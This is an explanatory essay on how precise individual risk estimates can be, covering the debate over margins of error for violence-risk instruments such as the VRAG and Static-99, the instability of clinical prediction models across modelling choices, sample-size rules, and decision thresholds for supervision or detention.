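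$$B_0 + B_1x \;\pm\; t\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{SS(X)}\right)}$$

Here $B_0 + B_1x$ is the height of the line at the person's score, $t$ is a multiplier close to 2, $\hat\sigma$ is the typical distance of individual observations from the line, $\bar x$ is the average score, and $SS(X)$ is the sum of squared differences from that average. The last two terms in the brackets shrink as the sample grows, but the 1 stays the same because it represents the differences between individuals.

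The formula works well in its proper setting, such as Cooke and Michie's example of height and weight. It doesn't carry over to reoffending, because researchers observe only whether an offender reoffended, not his odds of doing so. They therefore have no scatter of individual odds around the line from which to calculate $\hat\sigma$. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which depends entirely on the outcome's probability $p$. Imrey and Dawid therefore conclude that these intervals have no more foundation than the ones from 2007.

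Karl Hanson, one of the developers of Static-99, and Philip Howard made a different objection in 2010. They were willing to accept that an interval for one person's outcome runs from 0 (no new offence) to 1 (a new offence), but denied that we can learn anything about the instrument from this. A 95% range for a yes-or-no event has to include both outcomes whenever the probability is between 5% and 95%, whatever method produced the prediction.

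They asked readers to imagine a test that splits offenders into two groups, one with a 94% chance of reoffending and the other with a 6% chance. Such a test would revolutionise the prison service. Yet the interval for an individual in either group would run from 0 to 1, so the test would be useless by the critics' standard.

The same reasoning applies to the critics' preferred method. Cooke, writing for Scottish lawyers in *More prejudicial than probative* (2010), opposed using actuarial tests for decisions in individual cases and favoured structured professional judgement, which ends in a rating of low, moderate or high rather than a percentage. Hanson and Howard pointed out that these ratings still imply probabilities, since a "low" rating is useful only if it means a lower chance of violence than a "high" one. Unless "low" always means under 5% and "high" always means over 95%, the individual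 intervals for the two ratings also overlap.

Hart and Cooke presented the last version of the argument in *Another Look at the (Im‐)Precision of Individual Risk Estimates* (2013). They built a new instrument from data on 90 sex offenders, using the men's scores on the four parts of the Sexual Violence Risk-20, a checklist for structured judgement, as predictors. According to Imrey and Dawid, the follow-up averaged 4.2 years, and 16 of the men had a new investigation, charge or conviction for a sexual offence. The intervals for individual men were again very wide and overlapped almost completely, even between the riskiest third of the men and the rest. Hart and Cooke concluded that actuarial instruments can't estimate the probability of violence with reasonable precision until researchers understand its causes much better.

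They also published their computer code, from which Imrey and Dawid could tell that the intervals were ordinary confidence intervals for the average risk of all people with a given set of scores. The intervals are wide because 16 reoffenders are very few for a model with four predictors. With ten times as many similar men, they would be about a third as wide on the log-odds scale. Hanson and Howard reported that samples of 2,000 or more give narrow intervals for specific scores. So the 2013 study is good evidence against instruments developed on 90 people, but nobody was defending such instruments.

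### Group risk and individual risk

All three versions aimed at the same quantity, a risk that belongs to the man himself and may differ from the average of his category. Imrey and Dawid don't deny that such a thing might exist. Men differ in how much provocation they can stand and in how much of it they meet, so it is reasonable to imagine that each has his own probability of violence, $R_i$. The group risk, $R_G$, is then the average of the members' individual risks. An actuarial instrument estimates $R_G$ and applies it to the next man. (Skeem and Monahan adopt a definition of risk assessment that fits this, as estimating the likelihood of an outcome in a population.)

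Each man's outcome is observed only once, and single outcomes can't show how much individual risks vary. Imrey and Dawid show this by comparing two imaginary populations. In population A, everyone has a 60% risk of reoffending. In population B, 60% of people are certain to reoffend and 40% are certain not to. Random samples from the two populations look the same. If two people are picked at random from either one, the chance that both reoffend is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the chance that exactly one does is 0.48, and the chance that neither does is 0.16.

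The reason is easier to see from the variance of the outcomes, which has two components:

$$R_G(1-R_G) \;=\; \text{average of } R_i(1-R_i) \;+\; \text{variance of } R_i$$

The first component on the right is luck, the unpredictability that remains when we know each person's own risk. The second is how much risk differs between people. Luck accounts for the whole 0.24 in population A, and differences between people account for all of it in population B. A study that records one outcome per person can estimate only the total on the left, so even a larger sample can't separate the two components.

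Observing each person repeatedly would help tell the two populations apart. Over five separate periods, everyone in population B would do the same thing every time, but only about 9% of people in population A would. Doctors can estimate individual risks this way for migraines or epileptic seizures because they recur. For violence, Imrey and Dawid cite a project that held weekly interviews with 132 mentally ill people at high risk and with others who knew them. A parole board can't estimate a person's risk of reoffending by releasing him several times.

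An interval for a truly individual risk therefore can't be calculated from the kind of data behind these instruments, unless we assume something about how risks vary within a category. Hart, Michie and Cooke thought they had measured the individual margin of error and found it too wide, but their data couldn't provide that measurement. A clinician who offers an opinion about the same man can't observe his individual risk either. Imrey and Dawid note that a court that insisted on a narrow interval for individual risk would have to give up every form of risk assessment.

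Mossman and Sellke argue that an estimate can be useful even when its error for an individual is unknown, because if all we know about a man is his category, differences that we believe exist but can't specify shouldn't change what we do about him. Some men in category 7 may have a risk of 30% and others 80%, but if we can't tell which are which, we have no reason to treat this man as one rather than the other.

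### Betting on pennies

Mossman later made this point with a story. An aunt leaves her nieces, Mary and Kathy, nine large jars of pennies on condition that they use them for small bets. Every evening their cousin draws pennies at random and tells the sisters which jar each came from. Before he announces where a penny was minted, one sister names a price for a ticket that pays $1 if the penny came from the Denver mint, and the other decides whether to buy or sell at that price. He then returns the penny to its jar.

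After 618 draws, the sisters have a record for each jar. The numbers are the same as the VRAG's. In jar 4, for example, 19 of 111 draws were Denver pennies, and in jar 7, 41 of 74 were.

Each sister's safest price is her best estimate of the jar's share of Denver pennies, because the other sister can sell if the price is too high or buy if it is too low. Mary treats each jar separately. For a jar with $r$ Denver pennies in $n$ draws, she uses a Bayesian estimate, $(r + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$, which gives about 17 cents for jar 4. It also gives a price above zero for jar 1, even though none of the first 11 pennies drawn from it came from Denver. Kathy has heard that the share of Denver pennies changed steadily from year to year, so she fits a logistic regression to all nine jars. Her 95% interval for jar 4 is 16% to 24%, and she would gladly buy Mary's ticket at 17 cents.

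Both sisters are uncertain about what each jar contains, and their intervals describe that uncertainty. Neither can predict the next penny, but they still know what to pay for a ticket on it, based only on the jar's record.

Suppose Mary believed that a jar's record is meaningless for a single penny, so she ignored the jars and priced every ticket at 31 cents, the overall share of Denver pennies. An opponent who knew the jars' rates would sell her tickets on jars 1 to 4 and buy tickets on jars 5 to 9. Over the 618 draws, Mary would lose about $109, or nearly 18 cents per one-dollar ticket. Each bet was on a single penny, so the record must have been informative about single pennies.

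Mossman also uses the pennies to answer Hart and Cooke's claim that the instruments assume everyone has a stable, trait-like propensity for violence. The pennies differ in their position in the jar and the year they were minted, and some of these differences affect where each penny is likely to have come from. The sisters can rely on the jar, which is all they know about, without denying this or supposing that pennies have propensities.

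People make real decisions in the same way. Mossman describes a 50-year-old man who learns that half of the people with his diagnosis die within five years. He can't tell which half he will be in, but he would be unwise to ignore the figure when deciding whether to buy an annuity that starts paying at 65. Imrey and Dawid imagine a 50% chance that someone will attempt a murder within the next week. Nobody could predict whether the attempt would happen, but most of us would at least consider taking precautions.

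Hart, Michie and Cooke made an exception for low-stakes decisions that is hard to reconcile with their argument. A score that gave no information about an individual would be useless even for scheduling his appointments. If it is informative enough for that, it is still informative when deciding whether to detain him. A mistake about detention does more harm, however, so that decision ought to require stronger evidence.

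In the story, the next penny is assumed to come from one of the nine jars, but a man in Zurich or Tennessee doesn't come from the Ontario sample. Mossman calls the claim that an instrument's published rates apply equally to anyone "questionable". He also agrees with readers who object to confining people on the principles of rational betting. That objection is moral and would be just as strong if every interval were narrow.

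### Overlapping intervals

Hart, Michie and Cooke had a second argument, which doesn't involve setting $n$ to 1. They used the ordinary group intervals and treated two categories as different only if their intervals didn't overlap. By this rule, the VRAG's nine categories reduce to three (1 to 4, 5 to 7, and 8 to 9), and Static-99's seven reduce to two. They concluded that it is hard to say with much certainty even that one man's risk is higher than another's.

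The rule is too strict. Take VRAG categories 5 and 7, which it lumps together. The interval for category 5 ends at 44% and the interval for category 7 begins there. (With more decimal places they overlap by a fraction of a point.) To test the difference directly, we compare the two rates, 41 of 116 and 41 of 74. Together, 82 of 190 men reoffended, or 43.2%, so

$$z = \frac{0.554 - 0.353}{\sqrt{0.432 \times 0.568 \times \left(\frac{1}{116} + \frac{1}{74}\right)}} = \frac{0.201}{0.0737} \approx 2.7$$

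If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points.

The two methods disagree because they combine errors differently. If the two rates have standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, their 95% intervals separate only when the rates differ by more than about $1.96(s_1 + s_2)$. But one rate is unlikely to be far too high in the same study where the other is far too low, so the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$, which is smaller than the sum. When $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equal, two intervals that just touch correspond to a $z$ of about 2.8, well above the usual threshold of 1.96. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore enough to show a difference, but the rates may still differ when the intervals overlap.

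Comparing all 36 pairs of VRAG categories will turn up a few large gaps by chance, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single pair. The reoffending rate rises at every step from category 1 to category 9. Imrey and Dawid fitted a logistic regression to the nine categories and found a trend that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 samples. The regression also narrowed the intervals, because it used data from the other categories to estimate each one. The interval for category 7 shrank from 44–66% to 53–67%, and the interval for category 1 shrank from 0–26% to 2–6%. By the critics' rule, the VRAG now had five distinct levels of risk and Static-99 had four.

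This extra precision comes from assuming that the log-odds of reoffending rise by the same amount with each category. That assumption doesn't fit everywhere. For a Static-99 score of 0, the model's interval is 5% to 10%, but the observed rate was 13%. The VRAG's developers also chose its items to fit these same men, which created some of the trend. Results from new people are stronger evidence of a real difference between high and low scores, and the VRAG still ranks new people correctly about seven times in ten.

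### The problems that remain

Hart, Michie and Cooke were right that small categories are a real weakness. They suggested at least 500 people per category, which would give a margin of about 4 points either way for a rate near 50%. The VRAG's nine categories would then need at least 4,500 people instead of 618. The larger samples behind Static-99R have since come closer to the suggested size.

But a narrow interval can hide large differences. Hanson and Howard, who were defending the instruments, gave the example of a bin of coins from two faulty machines. One machine's coins land heads 60% of the time and the other's 40%. If a tester flips 10,000 random coins from the bin, he will get about 50% heads, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. That figure is accurate for the bin but wrong by ten points for every coin in it. If he instead tests batches that each come from one machine,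 the results will differ by more than expected by chance, and he will know something is wrong. Static-99R has two sets of norms because reoffending rates varied between samples in a similar way.

Hart, Michie and Cooke acknowledged that Wilson's formula assumes everyone is in the right category, which is a problem if raters in the field make more mistakes than the researchers did. Imrey and Dawid add that intervals are too narrow when they come from the same data that the developers used to choose and weight the items. For both reasons, a category's interval is best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

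In 2014 two forensic practitioners, DeClue and Zavodny, still advised colleagues not to report estimates of individual risk, because they found Hart and Cooke persuasive. Duggan and Sarkar (2026), in *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*, don't rely on the faulty intervals but still regard the step from group evidence to one person as unsolved. They suggest that Bayesian methods could help, since a Bayesian interval can be read directly as the range where the true value probably lies. That makes it easier to explain to a court, but Mary's Bayesian intervals still described whole jars and were almost identical to the group intervals from 2007.

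Duggan and Sarkar also give some weight to what clinicians learn from long experience and can't fully put into words. Some facts should override the table, such as a stroke that leaves a man unable to walk. Using that fact moves him to a narrower reference class, whose rate someone then has to estimate by judgement, but it doesn't reveal his individual risk. Follow-up studies are needed to show whether such adjustments improve predictions. Mossman thinks people who want to adjust the figures should have to prove that this improves predictions, because actuarial methods usually outperform the alternatives. Hart, Michie and Cooke saw no evidence that changing a statistical estimate by personal judgement makes it more accurate.

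## How much does one patient's estimate depend on the model that produced it?

The intervals in the dispute over the VRAG did not account for the choice of instrument, although another instrument, equally good on average, could have given the same man a different probability. Better evidence on this problem comes from medicine, where researchers have rebuilt prediction models thousands of times to see how much one patient's estimate changes.

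### Estimation, model and applicability uncertainty

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of uncertainty besides luck, which would remain even with the best possible model. Estimation uncertainty comes from limited data. A team that fits the same kind of model to another sample from the same population gets somewhat different weights. Model uncertainty comes from the team's choices, such as which predictors to use and whether to fit a regression or a neural network. Applicability uncertainty comes from using a model where the measurements or population differ from those it was built on. For example, one hospital may record a tumour's diameter and another its volume, or one may see twice as many cancers as the other.

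An ordinary confidence interval covers only estimation uncertainty, which is how much the estimate would vary if the model's developers had recruited other patients like theirs and done everything else the same way. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of CRASH, an online tool for patients with a brain injury. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval of 48% to 69%. That interval doesn't account for the developers' choice of predictors or for any differences between their patients and those at the hospital using the tool.

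Estimation uncertainty alone can make one patient's estimate vary widely. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) measured this uncertainty with data from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in which 2,851 of 40,830 heart attack patients (7%) died within 30 days. They used bootstrapping, refitting the model to random samples drawn with replacement from the data, each the same size as the original dataset. With all the patients, someone whose original estimate was 20% got estimates between 15% and 25% from the refitted models. With a random 500 patients, the range for such a person was about 0% to 80%. The AUC did not reveal this difference, since it was 0.80 for the model based on all the patients and 0.82 for the one based on 500.

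### The ovarian cancer study

Barreñada and colleagues compared all three kinds of uncertainty in a single example. Their models estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, which helps a doctor decide whether to refer the patient for specialised surgery. The models used six predictors, including age, the size of the tumour and the level of CA125, a substance measured in the blood. The researchers set aside 100 patients from Leuven in Belgium as a fixed test set and varied how they built the model:

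- 33 modelling choices, made up of 27 versions of logistic regression and 6 models based on decision trees
- 6 ways of handling the data, which differed in how they defined tumour size and filled in missing CA125 values
- 3 hospitals supplying the training data, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö

This gives 33 × 6 × 3 = 594 scenarios. The researchers repeated each one on 100 random training samples, so every test patient received 59,400 estimates. They did this for three sizes of training sample. The hospitals had only about 1,000 patients each, so the researchers used synthetic patients that imitated the real ones.

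For each patient, the 95% range is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the estimates. The researchers also calculated the share of models that disagreed with the majority about whether the patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for this decision. The table gives averages over the 100 patients. In the "samples only" columns, the researchers used their preferred logistic regression and changed only the training sample.

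| Training patients | 95% range, samples only | 95% range, all sources | Dissenting models, samples only | Dissenting models, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 points | 46 points | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 points | 41 points | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 points | 39 points | 1% | 11% |

Estimation uncertainty shrank roughly with the square root of the sample size, as expected, but total uncertainty hardly changed. With 10,000 training patients, the range of a patient's estimates still averaged 39 points, and one patient's estimates covered almost the whole scale. The average AUC was 0.93 whether the researchers varied only the samples or everything.

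However, the 39 points overstate the disagreement among *equally good* models. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and using some of them to decide referrals was worse than referring everyone. A careful statistician would also reject some of the scenarios. In a third of the scenarios, the researchers replaced a missing CA125 value with a median that depended on whether the tumour was malignant, which a doctor using the model doesn't know.

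A stricter comparison uses only the 27 logistic regressions, with the data and hospital held fixed. With 10,000 training patients, all were at least slightly useful, and their AUCs ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. Their estimates for a patient had an average range of 11 points, and 4% of them disagreed with the majority. The 11-point range is much smaller than 39 points, but still nearly three times the range from sampling alone.

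The choice of hospital mattered more for decisions. When only the hospital varied, an average of 8% of the logistic regressions led to a different decision from the majority. One model out of three is 33%, so the decisions must have differed for roughly a quarter of the patients. This is probably partly because the base rates differed. About 23% of the tumours in the Malmö data were malignant, compared with 37% in Leuven and 50% in Rome.

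Barreñada and colleagues think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty, because they never changed the six predictors. But they also note that malignancy was common in their data, and that ranges are usually narrower for rare outcomes.

### Unstable estimates and unstable decisions

In the ovarian study, a patient's estimates typically spread over 39 points, but only 11% of the models led to a different decision from the majority, because an estimate can move a long way without crossing the threshold. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, studied this by comparing logistic regression with neural networks. They trained each model 100 times on different samples, and another 100 times on the same sample with a different random seed each time. The seed, which has nothing to do with the patients, determines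 a network's starting weights and the order in which it processes the data.

Miller and Blume began with simulated patients, whose true risks they knew. With 5,000 training patients, every model classified about 74% of cases correctly. For patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%, the estimates from the standard logistic regression had a 95% range of 8 points, and those from the larger neural network had a range of 15 points. Changing only the random seed gave the network's estimates a range of 9 points. They call the effect of the seed comparable to that of new data, but the gap was wider with 500 training patients, where the ranges were 14 points for new seeds and 49 points for new data.

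The decision threshold in the simulation was about 53%. For patients with a true risk between 50% and 60%, two networks trained on different samples of 5,000 led to opposite decisions 17% of the time. For patients with a true risk below 30% or above 70%, this almost never happened.

Miller and Blume then used the GUSTO-I data. The networks again gave less stable estimates than logistic regression, and the estimates varied most among high-risk patients. But the decision threshold was only about 7%, so much of this variation didn't change the recommendation. For example, a patient with estimates of 25% from one network and 45% from another is well above the threshold either way.

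The more unstable an estimate is, the further it must be from the threshold for the decision to be stable. Riley and colleagues (2023) found that some patients with an estimate of 20% from the 500-patient model had a 15–20% chance of getting an estimate below a 10% threshold if the model were refitted. Even when the decision is stable, the estimate may still be unreliable. A doctor who tells a patient that her risk of dying is 45%, when another model would have estimated 25%, may be right to treat her but is giving her a poor idea of her prospects.

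### Can a model help patients on average if its individual estimates are unreliable?

A model can improve outcomes for a population even when nobody can trust its estimate for a particular patient, because the benefit across a population depends on how many people get the right treatment, whoever they are. Suppose two models each refer 500 of the same 1,000 women for surgery. They agree about 450 of these women, but each also refers 50 whom the other would not. If 10 women in each of these groups of 50 have cancer, the models find the same number of cancers and cause the same number of unnecessary referrals. A hospital would do equally well with either model, but the treatment of 100 women would depend on which one it used.

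Barreñada and colleagues argue that a benefit across the population is enough to justify basing decisions on a model, even if another model with the same benefit would advise the opposite for some patients. They add that doctors should acknowledge the uncertainty when discussing options with a patient, and that the model should inform the decision rather than dictate it.

They measured each model's usefulness on a scale where 0 means no better than the best policy without a model (here, referring everyone) and 1 means perfect decisions. With 10,000 training patients and all sources of uncertainty included, the median model scored 0.18. Of the 100 test patients, 51 had benign tumours, so a score of 0.18 is equivalent to sparing about 9 of those 51 specialised surgery without missing any cancers.

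This is a good reason to use model A instead of no model. A woman who knows only that her hospital uses A can expect a better result than if the hospital referred everyone. But it is a much weaker reason to follow A once somebody has also run B. In the imaginary example, 10 of the 50 women whom only B refers have cancer. Their risk is 20%, twice the hospital's threshold, so the hospital should refer them. The same is true of the 50 women whom only A refers, so the best policy is to refer both groups, which the hospital would not do if it followed either model alone. If only 2 women in each group had cancer, their risk would be 4%, and the hospital should refer neither group.

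When two models perform equally well on average but disagree about a patient, their recommendations aren't necessarily equally good for that patient. The choice between them matters little only if the patient's risk is close to the decision threshold. Riley and colleagues' 2025 paper describes a man who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if his risk were at least 5%. The fitted equation estimates his risk at 5.1%, but the average of his estimates over many bootstrap models is 4.7%, so accounting for uncertainty reverses the decision. Both estimates are close to 5%, so neither choice would be a serious mistake. If one model estimated 3% and another 60%, at least one would be badly wrong, and it would be worth paying for another test.

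Most hospitals have only one model for a given decision, so their doctors can't see these disagreements. They can reasonably use the model if it has improved decisions for patients like theirs, but its average benefit doesn't show that a particular patient's number is reliable. Riley and colleagues suggest calculating what share of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the threshold, and considering further information if the split is about 60 to 40. With only one model, that distribution normally reflects estimation uncertainty alone, so even a split of 95 to 5 may overstate the certainty.

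### Larger samples

The usual sample-size rules don't aim at precise estimates for individuals, so meeting them may not provide enough data to narrow the range. Barreñada and colleagues put the minimum for their preferred model at 359 patients, but with 400 patients, the estimates for one patient still ranged over 22 percentage points on average. Their minimum matches the number needed to estimate the *overall* share of malignant tumours to within 5 percentage points, which is (1.96/0.05)² × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 359.

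Another common rule limits overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit quirks of its own sample. Statisticians measure it with the calibration slope, which is 1 if predictions are as spread out as they should be and lower if they are too extreme. To get an average slope of $S$ with $p$ predictor parameters, the rule asks for

$$n = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln\!\left(1 - R^2/S\right)}$$

patients, where $R^2$ measures how well the predictors explain the outcome. With 10 parameters, an $R^2$ of 0.1 and a target slope of 0.9, this comes to 849.

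Even when models meet a target on average, an individual model can be far from it. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025) simulated models with four predictors, an AUC of 0.7 and an outcome rate of 10% in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*. When they chose the sample size to give a typical calibration slope of 0.9, only 54% of the models had a slope between 0.85 and 1.15. Raising that share to 80% took 2.7 times as many patients. For models with 18 or more predictors, the two targets required similar numbers of patients.

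Newer methods aim at the individual estimates themselves. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, base theirs on Fisher's information, a measure of how much the data reveal about a model's weights. In a logistic regression, the variance of the estimated log-odds for a patient with predictor values $x$ is approximately

$$\frac{x^{\mathsf T} I^{-1} x}{n}$$

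where $I$ is the average information from one patient. Researchers who can guess $I$ from earlier studies can work out in advance how wide the interval will be for each type of patient. It is wider for unusual patients, so a sample that is large enough for most people may be too small for a minority. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* recommends this approximation for quickly comparing sample sizes, followed by full simulations of the most promising ones, because it is less accurate with small samples or many predictors.

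All these calculations assume that the model's future patients will come from the same population as the sample. They address only estimation uncertainty and do not reduce the rest of the 39 points. Barreñada and colleagues point out that a very large dataset can even add uncertainty if its measurements are poor.

### Data from several hospitals, and simpler models

A study in several hospitals can show how much a model's performance varies between them, and each hospital can then check the model on its own patients and adjust it. Shared definitions also help, and specialists in ovarian tumours already have a standard set. These steps don't determine whether the developers should have used a regression or a neural network.

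Miller and Blume recommend choosing the more stable model when a simple and a complex one are equally accurate. That is sensible, but stability doesn't make a model accurate. A model that gave every heart attack patient a 7% risk of death would be perfectly stable but wouldn't help doctors decide whom to treat.

### Abstaining

A model can also withhold its estimate when it has seen too few similar patients. Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, estimate how many similar patients an estimate effectively rests on:

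$$N_* = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\text{variance of } \hat p}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the patient's estimated risk, and its variance comes from bootstrapping. The CRASH interval of 48% to 69% implies a standard error of about 5.5 points. The patient's estimate of 59% is therefore about as precise as a rate observed in 80 people like him.

Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model might require an effective sample size of at least 10. This is a lenient minimum, since for a patient with an estimated risk of 10% it allows a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, almost as large as the estimate. Some models would still often fall below it. Thomassen and colleagues fitted five types of model to data from 23,034 GUSTO-I patients. The median effective sample size for one of them, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), was 4, according to *Effective sample size quantifies uncertainty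 in individual risk*, a summary on HealthManagement.org.

The measure also assumes that the model is correct, so two models can both pass the test and still produce different estimates for the same patient. The five models had nearly identical AUCs of 0.82 or 0.83 in patients from other countries, but their risk estimates for many individuals differed substantially.

Abstaining also affects some groups more than others, because estimates are least certain for people who are underrepresented in the development data. Riley and colleagues describe a model for cancer patients starting chemotherapy whose estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups. If such a model abstained whenever its estimate was too uncertain, doctors would have to decide without it more often for Black patients.

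## When is an uncertain estimate good enough to act on?

Doctors have to decide whether to treat a patient, and parole boards whether to release a prisoner, even when they have no usable estimate. Mossman argues that people mostly estimate probabilities to decide what to do while the outcome is unknown, not to predict the outcome. If so, an imprecise estimate is a problem only when a more precise one could change the decision.

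A board is considering whether to supervise a man in the community or detain him. He is in VRAG category 7, which puts his estimated risk at 55%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 66%. We assume for now that the original rates apply to him.

### The decision threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the man will reoffend if the board does nothing. Let $A$ be the cost of acting needlessly, and $B$ the net loss from failing to act when action was needed. If the board acts, it does so needlessly with probability $1-p$, at an expected cost of $(1-p)A$. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is $pB$. Acting is the cheaper choice when $pB > (1-p)A$, which rearranges to

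$$p > \frac{A}{A+B}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so the board doesn't have to express either in money.

| Action | Assumed costs | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting | Position of the 44–66% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A = 1, B = 4 | 20% | 0.45 | 2.20 | Entirely above the threshold |
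| Detention | A = 1, B = 1 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.55 | On both sides of it |
| Very long detention | A = 3, B = 1 | 75% | 1.35 | 0.55 | Entirely below it |

Given these harms, the board should supervise the man rather than do nothing, and should not detain him for very long. Whether to order ordinary detention is a close decision.

$B$ is a *net* loss because even a justified detention, which may prevent an attack, takes away the man's liberty and costs the state money. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) gives a version of the formula that separates all four possible outcomes. If $U$ is the value of an outcome, $A$ is $U_{\text{true negative}} - U_{\text{false positive}}$ and $B$ is $U_{\text{true positive}} - U_{\text{false negative}}$.

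Ignoring the value of correct outcomes can noticeably change the threshold. The jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, and give correct verdicts no value, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or 91%. Jellema describes another proposal that keeps the ten-to-one ratio, with −10 for a false conviction and −1 for a false acquittal, but assigns +1 to a correct conviction and 0 to a correct acquittal. Then $A$ is 10, $B$ is 2, and the threshold is 83%.

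Jellema applies the method to an imaginary law that lets courts commit repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. He first assumes that failing to commit a dangerous man is ten times as bad as committing a harmless one. That gives a threshold of about 10%, which he rejects as far too low. He then sets the value of failing to commit a dangerous man at −1, committing a harmless one at −0.7, and correctly committing a dangerous one at −0.35, which gives 52%. Adjusting the values until the threshold looks reasonable means that the formula can't independently justify the threshold. But anyone who uses the formula to defend a threshold has to state how bad they think each error is, and others can then challenge those values.

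### Why the interval drops out of a single decision

Suppose the board must choose today, for this one man, between detention and release, and that the two errors are equally bad. It doesn't know the true rate in category 7, so it averages the costs over all the values the rate might have. If $\bar p$ is the mean of those values,

$$\text{expected cost of detaining} = A(1-\bar p), \qquad \text{expected cost of releasing} = B\bar p$$

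Neither expression includes the width of the interval. Each cost is a straight-line function of $p$, so the chance that the rate is ten points lower than the mean cancels an equal chance that it is ten points higher. If a board knows the risk is exactly 55%, the expected cost is 0.45 for detaining him and 0.55 for releasing him, so it should detain him. The costs and the decision are the same if the board thinks the risk is equally likely to be 45% or 65%, or even 10% or 100%.

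($\bar p$ is an average over the plausible values, which can differ slightly from the number a fitted model produces. For the man considering a prostate biopsy, it was 4.7% rather than 5.1%.)

Mossman and Sellke made the same point in *Avoiding errors about 'margins of error'*. If the threshold lies outside a category's interval, the board can be reasonably certain that knowing the true rate would not change its decision. If the threshold lies inside the interval, the estimate may well lead to the "wrong" decision, but it is still sensible to decide based on whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold.

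For this man, the 50% threshold is inside the interval. The Bayesian method that Mary used for her pennies gives about an 82% chance that the true rate is above 50%. If the true rate is 44%, the expected loss is 0.56 from detaining him and 0.44 from releasing him, so detaining him is worse by 0.12. If it is 66%, releasing him is worse by 0.32. Detaining him is therefore less likely to be a mistake than releasing him, and would lead to a smaller loss if it were one.

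This result holds for a single choice that can't wait, provided the costs simply add up and the mean already reflects everything the board knows. One of these conditions often fails.

### The value of more information

Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 45% or 65%, and the board could find out which before deciding. Each kind of error counts as a loss of 1.

Without the information, the board detains the man, with an expected loss of 0.45. With it, the board would release him if the risk was 45%, with an expected loss of 0.45, and detain him if it was 65%, with an expected loss of 0.35. The average is 0.40, so the information is worth 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, or one-twentieth of the loss from a needless detention. If obtaining the information would cause a greater loss than that, the board should decide without it.

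A wide interval is a reason to investigate further only if the investigation might change the decision. If a board is unsure whether a man's risk is 45% or 65%, and its threshold for supervision is 20%, it would supervise him in either case, so it has no reason to find out which figure is right. The same is true if the threshold is 75%, because the board would then decline to act at either figure.

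Unreliable information can also be worthless near the threshold. Suppose a second assessment identifies the true risk correctly 80% of the time. If it indicates 45%, the board's new mean is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 65% = 49%. This is just low enough to release the man, and the assessment is worth only 0.01. If it were correct 75% of the time, the new mean would be exactly 50%. The board could then do no better than detain him as before, so the assessment would be worth nothing.

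Learning more about the man himself may help the board more than a better estimate for his category. Suppose a fact the VRAG doesn't record divides category 7 into equal halves with risks of 30% and 80%. The board would release the first half and detain the second, and learning the fact would reduce the average loss from 0.45 to (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. Mossman and Sellke were right that differences nobody can identify shouldn't affect the decision, but trying to identify them can be well worthwhile.

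### Delay, review and milder measures

If a board can postpone its decision while information arrives, the delay is worthwhile when it does less harm than the information is worth, which is 0.05 in the first example. The man bears that harm if he waits in custody, and the public bears it if he waits outside.

Regular review has a similar effect. Jellema notes that it makes a needless detention less harmful, because a court can correct the error fairly soon. If reviews halved $A$, the threshold for detention would fall from 50% to 33%, and the man's whole interval would be above it. That assumes the reviews catch mistakes. Someone in a locked institution has few chances to show how he would behave outside, so a review may just repeat the original estimate.

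A milder measure can raise the threshold for a severe one. Suppose supervision costs 0.1 for anyone who undergoes it and prevents half of the offences. At a risk of 55%, the expected costs are:

- release without conditions: 0.55
- detention: 1 − 0.55 = 0.45
- supervision: 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.375

Supervision is the best choice. With these figures, supervision beats unconditional release above 20%. Detention still beats unconditional release above 50%, but it beats supervision only above 60%. This gives a decision-theoretic reason for the rule that the state should detain someone only if no less intrusive measure would reduce the risk enough. Jellema attributes this rule to the legal scholar Christopher Slobogin.

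### Errors shared by many cases

A policy applies the same estimate to many people, so any error in the estimate affects all of them and doesn't average out. If a prison system detains 1,000 men from category 7, it should expect about 450 of the detentions to be needless, however wide the interval is. If the true rate were known to be 55%, the number would usually fall between about 420 and 480. Because the rate might be anywhere from 44% to 66%, the number could be as low as 340 or as high as 560.

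An authority can still ignore this wider range if it cares only about the expected total. The range matters when harm grows faster than the number of errors, for example because a bad result would fill the prisons or destroy public trust in the parole system.

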